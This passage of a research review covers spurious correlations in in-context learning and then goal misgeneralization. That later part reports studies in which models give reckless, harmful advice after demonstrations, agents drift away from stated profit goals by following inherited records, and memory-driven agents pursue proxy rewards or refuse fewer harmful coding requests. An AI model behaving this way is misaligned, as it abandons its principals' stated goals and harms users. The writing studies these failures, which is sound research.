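For the second change, Harutyunyan and colleagues inserted a separate query after each labelled example and scored the network only on these queries. They drew the queries so that all four combinations of label and background were equally likely. The background still predicted the label in the examples, but it was right only half the time in the queries. This is like pretraining on examples from the original hospital and queries from the lottery hospital, where the best slope on the number of tests is zero. The network could not use the inserted queries when it processed later examples, so a single pass gave a prediction for every context length up to 512.

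Balanced queries did not help on the original images because the embeddings contained little information about the background. A linear classifier trained on 512 examples identified the bird with about 95% accuracy but the background with only 65%. The researchers therefore made a harder version, Waterbirds-severe, by adding a fixed vector to the embeddings of images with one background and subtracting it from the others. The vector had the same norm as an average embedding. After this change, a linear classifier could identify the background perfectly.

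The table gives the accuracy with 512 examples. The last three methods use only the examples in the context. GroupDRO trains a classifier to minimize the error on the worst label-feature combination, so it requires a background label for each example.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds-severe |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| With shuffled positions | 92.6% | 77.5% |
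| With balanced queries | 86.9% | 82.1% |
| With both | 92.0% | 90.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary classifier | 88.5% | 75.7% |
| GroupDRO | 91.1% | 86.9% |

The transformer with both changes beat every standard method on the severe version and on CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and few examples show blond men. On CelebA, balanced queries raised the accuracy of the transformer with shuffled positions from 26.0% to 68.5%.

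But the transformer had an advantage over the standard methods because it had been pretrained on data with the same spurious feature. With 16 examples from Waterbirds-severe, it reached 75.9%, while all three standard methods were below 4%. A context with eight examples per class probably contains no unusual backgrounds, so it doesn't show whether the labels refer to the bird or the background. The transformer must have learned in pretraining which to use.

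A simpler option is to balance the context. With 32 examples of each combination and shuffled positions, a transformer that was otherwise trained normally reached 90.4% on the original images. But this requires knowing the background of every example in each new context, while the method with balanced queries needs this information only in pretraining.

### A stronger background cue

Harutyunyan and colleagues then tested whether the transformer trained on the original Waterbirds with both changes could handle other tasks. Swapping the two labels lowered its accuracy on the worst combination by only about 5 points, so it was using the labels in the context. It also distinguished pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy, given 100 examples and no spurious feature. But on Waterbirds-severe it relied entirely on the background, getting 100% of the common combinations right and 0% of the rare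 ones.

The researchers suggest that the transformer had learned to ignore the particular background signal in the original images. As evidence, they found that the background became harder to recover from its later layers. They also tested whether it could predict the background from examples in which bird and background were unrelated, and it reached only 58.5%, though this is weak evidence because a linear classifier reached only about 65%.

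Another possible explanation is that the network follows the strongest signal that predicts the label. In the original embeddings the bird is a much stronger signal than the background, so this strategy could work well. In the severe version the background is the strongest signal, and the same strategy would produce exactly the observed 100% and 0%.

### Training on varied tasks

A more general learner would have to work out from each context which feature is spurious. To train one, Harutyunyan and colleagues generated many tasks from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They used 191 categories for training and held out 48, including all amphibians and mammals. For each sequence, they picked two categories and up to 199 positions in the image embedding. In 10% of the images of each category, they overwrote these positions with values from an image of the other category.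 The values at these positions therefore matched the label in 90% of the examples, but in only half of the queries.

The best version also received the label-feature combination of each example. A quarter of its queries were exact copies of earlier examples, which encouraged it to develop induction heads. These are attention circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current item and copy what came after it. The copies shortened the initial training plateau from 10,000 steps to about 3,000 but improved accuracy only slightly.

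On rare combinations from the held-out categories, this version reached 99.1% with 400 examples, compared with 99.0% for GroupDRO and 98.4% for an ordinary classifier. Even a transformer trained without balanced queries scored 98.2%, so the test was too easy to show much difference between the methods. The Waterbirds results are more informative because the transformer had never trained on that dataset. With 256 examples it reached 92.2%, about the same as nearest neighbour and above GroupDRO's 89.8%. On Waterbirds-severe, however, it scored 2.3%, compared with 78.6% for GroupDRO.

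The researchers varied the length of the added background vector and found that the transformer could handle it up to about 40% of the average embedding norm. Overwriting some positions with values from real images during pretraining probably never produced such a strong signal across the whole embedding, so the network had not learned to handle it. Shuffling made this failure worse, and the researchers could not explain why. Versions trained without shuffling scored between 57% and 64% on Waterbirds-severe.

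A theoretical result also shows that variety in training can determine whether a network learns a shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer that must find an earlier occurrence of a trigger symbol and copy the symbol after it. If the distance between the two triggers varies enough across training sequences, the network learns an induction head, which works on new sequences. Otherwise, it learns to copy from a fixed position and fails when the distance changes. The iNaturalist tasks varied which positions were spurious but not the strength of the spurious signal, and the network failed when that strength changed.

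### Instrumental variables

Balanced queries require someone to identify the spurious feature during pretraining. An instrumental variable, such as the lottery mentioned earlier, does not even require a record of the confounder. Suppose a hospital assigns extra tests by lottery on top of those its doctors order. Let W be the result of the lottery and Z the severity of illness, independent and each with variance 1, and suppose that tests do lengthen the stay:

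X = W + Z and Y = 0.5X + Z.

Least squares gives X a slope of 0.5 + 1/2 = 1, twice the true effect. Two-stage least squares avoids this error:

1. Regress the number of tests on the lottery result. The slope is 1, so the predicted number of tests is W, the part due to the lottery alone.
2. Regress the length of stay on this prediction. Since Y = 0.5W + 1.5Z and Z is unrelated to W, the slope is 0.5, the true effect.

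Liang and colleagues list three conditions for this to work. There must be at least as many instruments as features, the instruments must correlate with the features, and they must be uncorrelated with the part of the outcome that the features do not explain. The last condition is the hardest to check. If lottery winners also got quieter rooms that shortened their stays by 0.2, the estimate would fall to 0.3, and nobody could detect the error from records of W, X and Y. The error is larger when the instrument is weak. If the lottery changed the number of tests by only 0.1W, the quieter rooms would move the estimate to 0.5 − 0.2/0.1 = −1.5.

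To show that a transformer can carry out both stages, Liang and colleagues rewrote the procedure as a series of small corrections. Let W, X and Y now stand for the instruments, features and outcomes of all the examples. Θ holds the slopes of the first stage and β those of the second. Each step updates both:

Θ ← Θ − ηWᵀ(WΘ − X) and β ← β − αΘᵀWᵀ(WΘβ − Y),

where η and α are step sizes and ᵀ marks a transpose. They prove that, with small enough steps, β approaches the two-stage estimate exponentially fast, although its updates begin before Θ has settled. A block of two attention layers can perform one such step. The first layer predicts each example's features from its instruments, and the second corrects Θ and β. Repeating the same block many times carries out the whole procedure.

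They then trained a transformer, which applied a two-layer block ten times, on simulated tasks with five features, ten instruments and 50 examples. The confounder affected the examples but not the queries, so using the confounded part of the relation made predictions worse. The unconfounded queries served the same purpose as the balanced queries for Waterbirds. In *Transformers with Endogenous In-Context Learning*, by contrast, the confounder also affected the outcomes that the network learned to predict.

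With 20 to 50 examples, the trained transformer was nearly as accurate as two-stage least squares, and both were better than ordinary least squares. The transformer did better than two-stage least squares when the instruments were weak, when the features depended on the squares of the instruments, and when there were only three instruments for five features. The researchers take these results as a sign that the transformer can handle harder problems than two-stage least squares can.

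However, these last two tests violate the conditions above. Three instruments cannot identify five effects, and the simulated instruments are uncorrelated with their own squares, so two-stage least squares has only chance correlations to use. The transformer learned in pretraining that effects are usually close to zero, so it could reduce its average error by pulling uncertain estimates towards zero, as ridge regression does. This would give it an advantage even without better information about the individual effects.

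The experiments also do not show that the transformer can find an instrument, because the instruments always had their own place in the input and were always unrelated to the confounder. A learner could in principle use group membership as an instrument if hospitals differ in how many tests they order but not in how ill their patients are. It would need information that the patients are equally ill across hospitals.

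### Correlates that flip within the context

A learner might also recognize spurious features by their instability. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, pretrained a network to find rules such as "fever and cough, or chills and body aches" in a table of true-or-false variables. Each training table had 24 to 48 examples, 6 to 12 variables from which Phua built the rule, and three spurious variables. In one half of the examples, a spurious variable was true for 30% of positive cases and 70% of negative ones. Phua reversed these percentages in the other half, and shuffled the examples to hide the two halves, so that the network would have to detect that the variable worked in some examples and failed in others.

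But the two halves cancel out, so over the whole table each spurious variable is true for about 50% of positive cases and 50% of negative ones. After shuffling, it looks almost exactly like a coin flip. The only trace of the design is a correlation of about 0.16 among the spurious variables, and even together they don't help predict the label. The network can therefore learn to ignore irrelevant variables, but training doesn't reward it for comparing groups. For that, the groups would have to be visible, and the spurious variables would have to correlate with the label even after the groups were pooled, as the size of the patient's file did in the earlier two-hospital example.

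Phua tested the trained network by adding up to 32 distractors, variables that were not in the rule but agreed with the label at a chosen rate. Accuracy stayed above 92% in every setting and was 97.6% with 32 distractors that agreed with the label 90% of the time. In describing the test, Phua does not mention removing this agreement from the scored cases. If it remained, a network could have done well by using the distractors, since at 90% agreement a majority vote of three of them would be right 97.2% of the time. The results with weaker distractors still suggest that the network can find a rule among many irrelevant variables. Phua did not train a version without the flipping variables, so it is unclear whether they contributed.

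### Pretraining on interventions

A direct way to teach a network to predict what happens when someone sets a variable is to train it on such cases. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* does this with 100,000 simulated systems of 3 to 10 variables. The researchers ran each system twice, once undisturbed and once with an intervention that fixed a variable, shifted it or moved it along a set path. The network received the undisturbed series and a description of the intervention, and had to predict a variable's value after the intervention. Relying on a spurious correlation would therefore have increased its training error.

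The researchers trained a small recurrent network for 11 minutes and compared it with a regression fitted separately to each test system. In 157 queries, the variable that was set had no causal path to the variable being predicted. The network should have had its greatest advantage in these queries, but it had a lower error than the regression in only 45% of them. Its largest gains came where the spurious correlation was stronger than 0.3. Over all queries, the network predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the regression.

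The paper also interprets the network's low predictions in non-causal queries, which averaged 15.7 while the true values averaged 34.0, as a sign that it had learned to identify the lack of an effect. But an intervention with no effect leaves a variable at its usual level, so a network that had learned this would have predicted values close to 34. A control gives better evidence that the network had learned something about interventions. When the researchers replaced the intervened variable in the description with a random one, the average prediction for that variable changed by 33%, but the average non-causal prediction changed by only 13%.

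So far, this is a proof of concept. The network was tiny, and the simulations had no hidden confounders that persisted over time, so they did not include the problem Bai's forecasting models had with a hidden confounder.

Another design uses the true effect as the training label. In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer simulated datasets and a query naming a quantity, such as a treatment's average effect. The transformer learned to return an estimate and a confidence region. They prove that the estimates become as precise as the data allow under certain conditions on the pretraining tasks. In their experiments, the transformer generally had the lowest error of the methods they compared and took about 0.02 seconds per dataset.

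This design rewards a learner for finding the effect rather than for predicting the outcome, but the learner still needs informative data. Every quantity in the theory depends only on the distribution of the recorded variables, so the two hospitals described earlier, whose records are indistinguishable, would get the same answer.

### Adapting to the current group

All of these methods try to make a learner ignore what is specific to one group. *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023) argues that invariance methods discard too much useful information. It proposes that a learner should instead use examples from the current group to adapt to it, including to correlates that are valid only there.

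In-context risk minimization, a method from Gupta and colleagues, trains a transformer on sequences that each come from a single group. The transformer predicts each input's label from that input and the earlier inputs, but not the earlier labels. At test time, it receives unlabelled inputs from a new group. Gupta and colleagues prove that with no context, the ideal version of this learner makes the same predictions as a model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data. With a long context from one of the training groups, it approaches the best predictor for that group.

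Adapting can also recover a stable relation. In one of their examples,

y = αx₁ + βμ₂ + e,

where μ₂ is the group's average of a second feature, x₂, and e is noise. Suppose that x₁ is a patient's age and x₂ the severity of illness, and that recovery takes longer in hospitals whose patients are sicker on average, perhaps because the staff are busier. An ordinary regression on x₁ and x₂ has to use the individual patient's severity as a substitute for the hospital's average. If age and severity are correlated, the slope on age is then biased. A learner that can estimate the average from unlabelled records of other patients can recover the correct slope, α.

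The table gives average accuracy on new groups in four image datasets. In the last column, the training sequences mixed examples from all groups.

| Dataset | Groups | Ordinary training | No context | 100 unlabelled examples | Same, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angles | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
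| Tiny ImageNet-C | Types of distortion | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

For handwriting and rotated digits, the gain came from adapting to the group, since it appeared only with context and mostly disappeared when training mixed the groups. This is plausible because seeing a few other characters by the same writer can help identify an ambiguous one. For the hospital images, the whole gain was present without context, and adding context slightly reduced accuracy. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on sequences had taught the network to extract better features. The large improvement on new hospitals is therefore not evidence that the network adapted to them.

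### When is adapting better than ignoring?

Suppose that half of all hospitals give more tests to sicker patients, with X = Z + u, and half give more tests to healthier ones, with X = −Z + u. As before, Y = Z and all the variances are 1. Across all hospitals, X and Y are uncorrelated, so both a pooled learner and one that ignores X have an error of 1.0. A learner that identifies the type of hospital can use a slope of 0.5 or −0.5 and reduce its error to 0.5. If it picks the wrong type, its error is 2.5. Adapting is therefore better than ignoring X only if the learner picks the wrong type less than a quarter of the time. A more cautious learner could use a smaller slope when the type is unclear.

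The learner can recognize the type of hospital from labelled examples, which show directly whether more tests go with longer or shorter stays. Unlabelled records of X don't help if Z and u are Gaussian, because X then has the same distribution in both types of hospital. They would help only if they contained some other clue, such as a form that only one type of hospital uses, and the learner had seen that clue in pretraining.

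The theory in *Context is Environment* has a similar limit. Its proof for new groups describes each group by how common each label is and how the features are distributed for each label. The proof covers a new group only if its description is closer to that of a training group than to that of any training group with its two labels swapped. A complete reversal of a spurious correlation can easily break this condition. The researchers also warn that in-context learners might adapt to "toxic spurious correlations" that are highly predictive in some groups.

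Later experiments support adapting to a local correlate when it remains informative. In the simulated hospital records of *Entangled by Design*, for instance, making TabPFN ignore the artefact slightly increased its error at new sites. Adapting is the wrong approach in the severe version of Waterbirds, where the queries had no link between background and label. It is also wrong if someone is about to intervene, as in the forecasting simulations.

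### Can ordinary training favour causes?

Special training may not always be necessary. In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) identify conditions under which ordinary gradient descent leads a transformer to rely almost entirely on causes. The spurious features in their theory are descendants, meaning variables that the outcome affects, like the size of a patient's file in the earlier example.

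Zhang and colleagues call the mechanism "correlation crowding-out". If the causal features are strongly correlated with one another, the weights along their dominant shared direction grow quickly while the others stay small. Attention then shifts towards the causes and away from the descendants. They prove this for a simplified transformer trained on data from a minimal causal chain, and report the same pattern in experiments with images and text.

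A linear model gives some intuition for why the correlation matters. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Suppose five causes and a separate descendant each have variance 1. If the causes always move together, the variance along their shared direction is 5, so the model learns from them much sooner than from the descendant. If the causes predict the outcome almost perfectly, little error remains for the descendant to reduce.

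In the earlier example, severity left much unexplained, so a linear model trained for long enough would eventually use the file too, even if it learned about severity first. The speed advantage can also favour the wrong features, as it may have with the staining in the skewed Camelyon17 images.

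## What follows for goal misgeneralization?

The learners described so far make predictions, and a spurious correlate makes those predictions wrong. A system that acts can also pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent keeps its capabilities after a shift but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

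*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. In training, a partner bot often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence. When they replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles and followed the partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could observe its own rewards. This goal misgeneralization was worse than incompetence, since an agent that did nothing would have scored about zero.

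The reward in this example was correct throughout, so the problem differs from that of a badly specified reward, where the agent scores highly on the reward while doing something its designers did not want. An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both problems.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learner. It requires that the model be able to do the intended task in the new setting, with at most some quick tuning, but that its behaviour there fit a different goal. The model doesn't need to represent or want that goal internally.

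### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

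An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so its success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at dodging monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

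The agent could have been aiming for the wall at the end of the level or just running right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions next to the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

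Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. But 2% is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of levels that separated two goals in three maze games. Ordinary training needed about 1% of these levels in one game and about 10% in the other two.

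Rare exceptions to a spurious correlation may not be enough to remove a policy that relies on it. If the policy fails completely in 1% of levels and is perfect in the rest, its average reward is within 1% of the best possible, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may leave the policy in place.

If the coin is at the end of every training level, adding more levels doesn't help the agent learn the intended goal. Suppose an ideal learner starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of "run right", because this is simpler than "get the coin". Both goals lead to the same behaviour and reward in these levels, so the odds are still 3 to 1 after 100,000 of them. This resembles the common trend discussed earlier, where adding groups did not reduce the spurious slope. Varying the obstacles makes the agent more competent, but the coin's position must vary for training to show which goal the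 designers meant.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two goals if they have the same set of optimal policies on all the training distributions. An agent trained under this condition may pursue either goal elsewhere. The result does not establish which goal is more likely, but Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler or that provide more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, an agent had trained to reach a yellow line, with no indication of whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

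### The same argument for demonstrations

The argument can be carried over to in-context learning in four steps:

1. The demonstrations in a prompt fit two goals equally well.
2. They share a source, such as a template, a user or a period, so whatever makes the two goals agree in one demonstration makes them agree in all of them.
3. The model adopts one of the goals, and its prior determines which.
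4. A later query separates the goals, and the model competently pursues the wrong one.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as j + o − 6. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, so the computer always asked for two values before it answered. In tests with one or three unknowns, Gopher generalized correctly. With no unknowns, it asked a needless question, such as "What's 6?", and then gave the answer. The dialogues fit both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". Gopher made this mistake even though the prompt also told it to give the answer once all the values were known.

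This result comes from one task and an old model, and a needless question does little harm. But the result shows that ten demonstrations with a shared feature can produce goal misgeneralization without any change to the weights.

The evidence varies by step. An experimenter can produce the first and last steps by choosing the examples and the query. The classification prompts described earlier, in which models chose between two features that fitted equally well, also provide evidence for the third. The case for the second step occurring in real prompts rests mostly on analogy with prediction tasks, where a spurious feature stayed correlated with the outcome because the examples came from the same hospital or period. No study appears to have varied the number of independent sources for a set of goal demonstrations.

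### Eight pieces of bad advice

Examples in a prompt can also change how a model behaves on unrelated questions. Researchers first observed this after finetuning and called it emergent misalignment. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, can start giving harmful answers about other things. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this effect consistently in only two of 12 open models.

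Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, studied the in-context version. Their prompts contained eight questions answered with reckless financial advice, followed by one of 64 test questions, many unrelated to money. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, and people who did not know which condition each answer came from checked a sample. Across ten sets of examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the same advice appeared as documents to consult. Reckless advice about extreme sports gave similar results, 32.3% and 0.8%. Excluding every test question related to money, physical danger, health or crime barely changed the gap.

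The next table comes from a test with a single set of financial examples, which the researchers presented to Gemini in different ways.

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations (question and answer) | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Same log, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 52.3% |
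| Documents, with an instruction to continue the pattern | 68.0% |

The instruction to continue produced no misaligned answers when sensible advice of the same length replaced the harmful content, so the effect required both the harmful content and a cue to continue it.

The results differed greatly between models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial demonstrations. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but each condition had only 32 answers, so a true rate of up to about 9% could have gone unnoticed. A set of smaller open models showed no consistent effect either.

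This result resembles CoinRun in one respect. All eight example answers were about money, so they fitted both "be reckless about money" and "be reckless about everything", and Gemini often followed the broader rule. Sensible answers on other topics would have ruled out the broader rule. But in goal misgeneralization, the examples are supposed to convey an acceptable goal that the learner misses, and these examples of reckless advice didn't convey an acceptable goal.

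Imitation of a persona explains the results better. Describing a misaligned persona, without giving any examples, raised the rate to 68.8%, about as much as the most effective presentation of the advice did. Labelling the examples as negative removed the effect, as expected if Gemini was continuing a role the prompt had set up. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary instruction following would also explain why the instruction to continue mattered. They found a direction in another model's activity that tracked the effect, but changing the activity along it did not reliably change the behaviour.

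*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a Bayesian version of the persona account, in which each example is evidence about a hidden concept. Suppose the odds of a reckless persona start at 1 to 1,000, and each reckless answer is four times as likely under that persona as under the usual one. The probability of the reckless persona is then 6% after three examples, 51% after five and 94% after seven. This would explain why behaviour can change suddenly as examples accumulate. If every example is equally likely under both concepts, as in CoinRun, the probability stays the same however many examples there are.

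Gemini showed a different pattern. With financial examples, its rate was already about 40% after two examples, stayed there up to eight, and fell to 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. This pattern came from one set of examples, so it may partly reflect their content.

### Inherited and remembered behaviour

An agent's context often contains a record of earlier actions, which can serve as demonstrations even if nobody intended them to. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, instructed models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while other messages urged them to reduce emissions. Working alone for 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal. The researchers then had newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps, when it had drifted towards low-emission stocks. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while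 GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the stated goal.

In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal. The version of Sonnet that reasons before answering mostly succeeded, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

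These agents had an explicit goal in the prompt but followed a record that contradicted it. This mistake looks more like imitation than a wrong choice between two goals that fit equally well. Some of the drift was unrelated to goals. In one setting, models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. Stating more clearly that the budget included existing holdings fixed this for GPT-5-mini.

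Some agents store their experiences and retrieve them for later tasks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated actions that had earned good feedback even though they now harmed the user or the company. A service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for, and a medical agent suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this most often and GPT-5 least. The researchers wrote the cases to provoke the behaviour, so the rate does not measure how common it is in practice.

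The medical case comes closest to CoinRun, if reassurance was the right response in the earlier cases. The refund case also involves a badly specified reward, since good customer feedback is not the same as good service for the company. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes agents in such cases as maximizing a proxy reward, given their memory, instead of the true reward.

Harmless experience may also have side effects. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarize its strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With these summaries in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, compared with 99.4% when its memory was empty. One possible explanation is that refusing was never the right response in the software tasks, so the rules "help" and "help if the request is acceptable" fitted them equally well. But some of the drop may come simply from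 having more text in the context.

### Is reliance on a feature a goal?

One objection to the comparison is that a predictor that relies on a spurious feature has no goal. Shah and colleagues use the term "goal" broadly enough to include such predictors. They cite a pneumonia classifier that gave higher probabilities of pneumonia to X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients, and say one can interpret its goal as detecting the hospital. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious, because capabilities and goals are hard to separate in ordinary prediction.

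The objection is right about most of the evidence on tabular and forecasting models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes an agent's model of how the world works from its model of what is valuable. A planner that uses a confounded sales forecast may waste money on promotions, but its goal is still to increase sales. It has a false belief about how to do that, which a better forecast would correct. If the planner had learned to value the promotions themselves, a better forecast would only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. Evidence that in-context learners misjudge effects therefore supports, only by analogy, the claim that their goals can go wrong.

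Another objection is that a user can simply state the goal, which often works. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to continue the reckless pattern, 40% to 56% of its answers were misaligned. A system message that described the material as untrusted evidence reduced this to zero in 105 answers per condition. But whoever wrote the message had to know which part of the context was the problem, and the researchers did not test attacks designed to get around it. Gopher's needless questions and the failures to switch goals in the stock market show that models do not always follow a stated goal. Obedience in simple conflicts is also a poor guide to whether a model is prone to inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more reliably than any other model outside the GPT-5 family, yet Menon and colleagues found it prone to such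 drift.

Effects in context also end with the context, and they tend to be weaker than the effects of finetuning. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found that, across 18 models, four demonstrations changed behavioural traits by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.57 for a small finetuned adapter. But an agent with a memory can bring the effect back. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes systems that retrieve strategies from past tasks and insert them into later prompts, so behaviour can change over time while the weights stay fixed. Menon and colleagues showed that one agent's record can also affect another agent. Deleting a bad record is still much easier than retraining a model, provided someone notices it.

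### Separating the candidate goals

The CoinRun results suggest adding demonstrations in which the candidate goals lead to different behavior. For Gopher, this could be a dialogue about 6 + 2 in which the computer answers immediately. Tong and colleagues found that models are more accurate when the examples identify the rule than when they are ambiguous, but a model may not use the contrast. In the experiments described earlier, language models often kept using a preferred feature when half of the examples contradicted it, and adding randomized series did not correct a forecasting model's estimates for confounded series.

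The form of a demonstration also matters. In *StellaVLA* (2026), robots received a demonstration of the task as context. Images alone worked slightly better than text alone on familiar tasks but encouraged a shortcut. A structured description of the subgoals and movements removed much of the shortcut. It leaves out incidental details of the scene, so they can't become candidates for the goal.

A person has to think of the wrong goal before they can write a contrasting example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this in training by using an adversary, a program that picks levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If a mouse runs to the corner instead of to the cheese, the adversary will favour levels with the cheese away from the corner. In that maze, the method worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about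 10%. The adversary needs a correct reward for every level it picks, which a prompt doesn't provide. One could instead search for queries where the candidate goals imply different answers and ask the user for the correct ones.

Asking is worthwhile if its drawbacks are smaller than the probability of choosing the wrong goal times the harm this would do. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest keeping every function that fits the training data and deferring to a person when the functions disagree, though they warn that requiring unanimity may make a system too cautious. There seems to be no direct test of whether clarifying questions prevent goal misgeneralization in context. The model also has to ask questions for the right reason, since Gopher's mistake was to ask unnecessary ones.

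Sometimes a model can resolve the ambiguity without asking. *Masked IRL* (2025) gave GPT-5 the vague command "Stay away", a robot's demonstrated path, and the shortest path between the same points. If the demonstrated path bends around a table, the model can infer that the user meant "Stay away from the table". This works only if the demonstration differs from what the robot would have done anyway.

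A test of an in-context learner's goal should use queries for which the candidate goals lead to different answers, as in the moved-coin and permeable-wall tests. It needs a baseline like the invisible coin to show how often the model would satisfy the intended goal by accident. It should also include a version that states the goal directly instead of giving demonstrations. If the model fails that version too, it may lack the competence to do the task.
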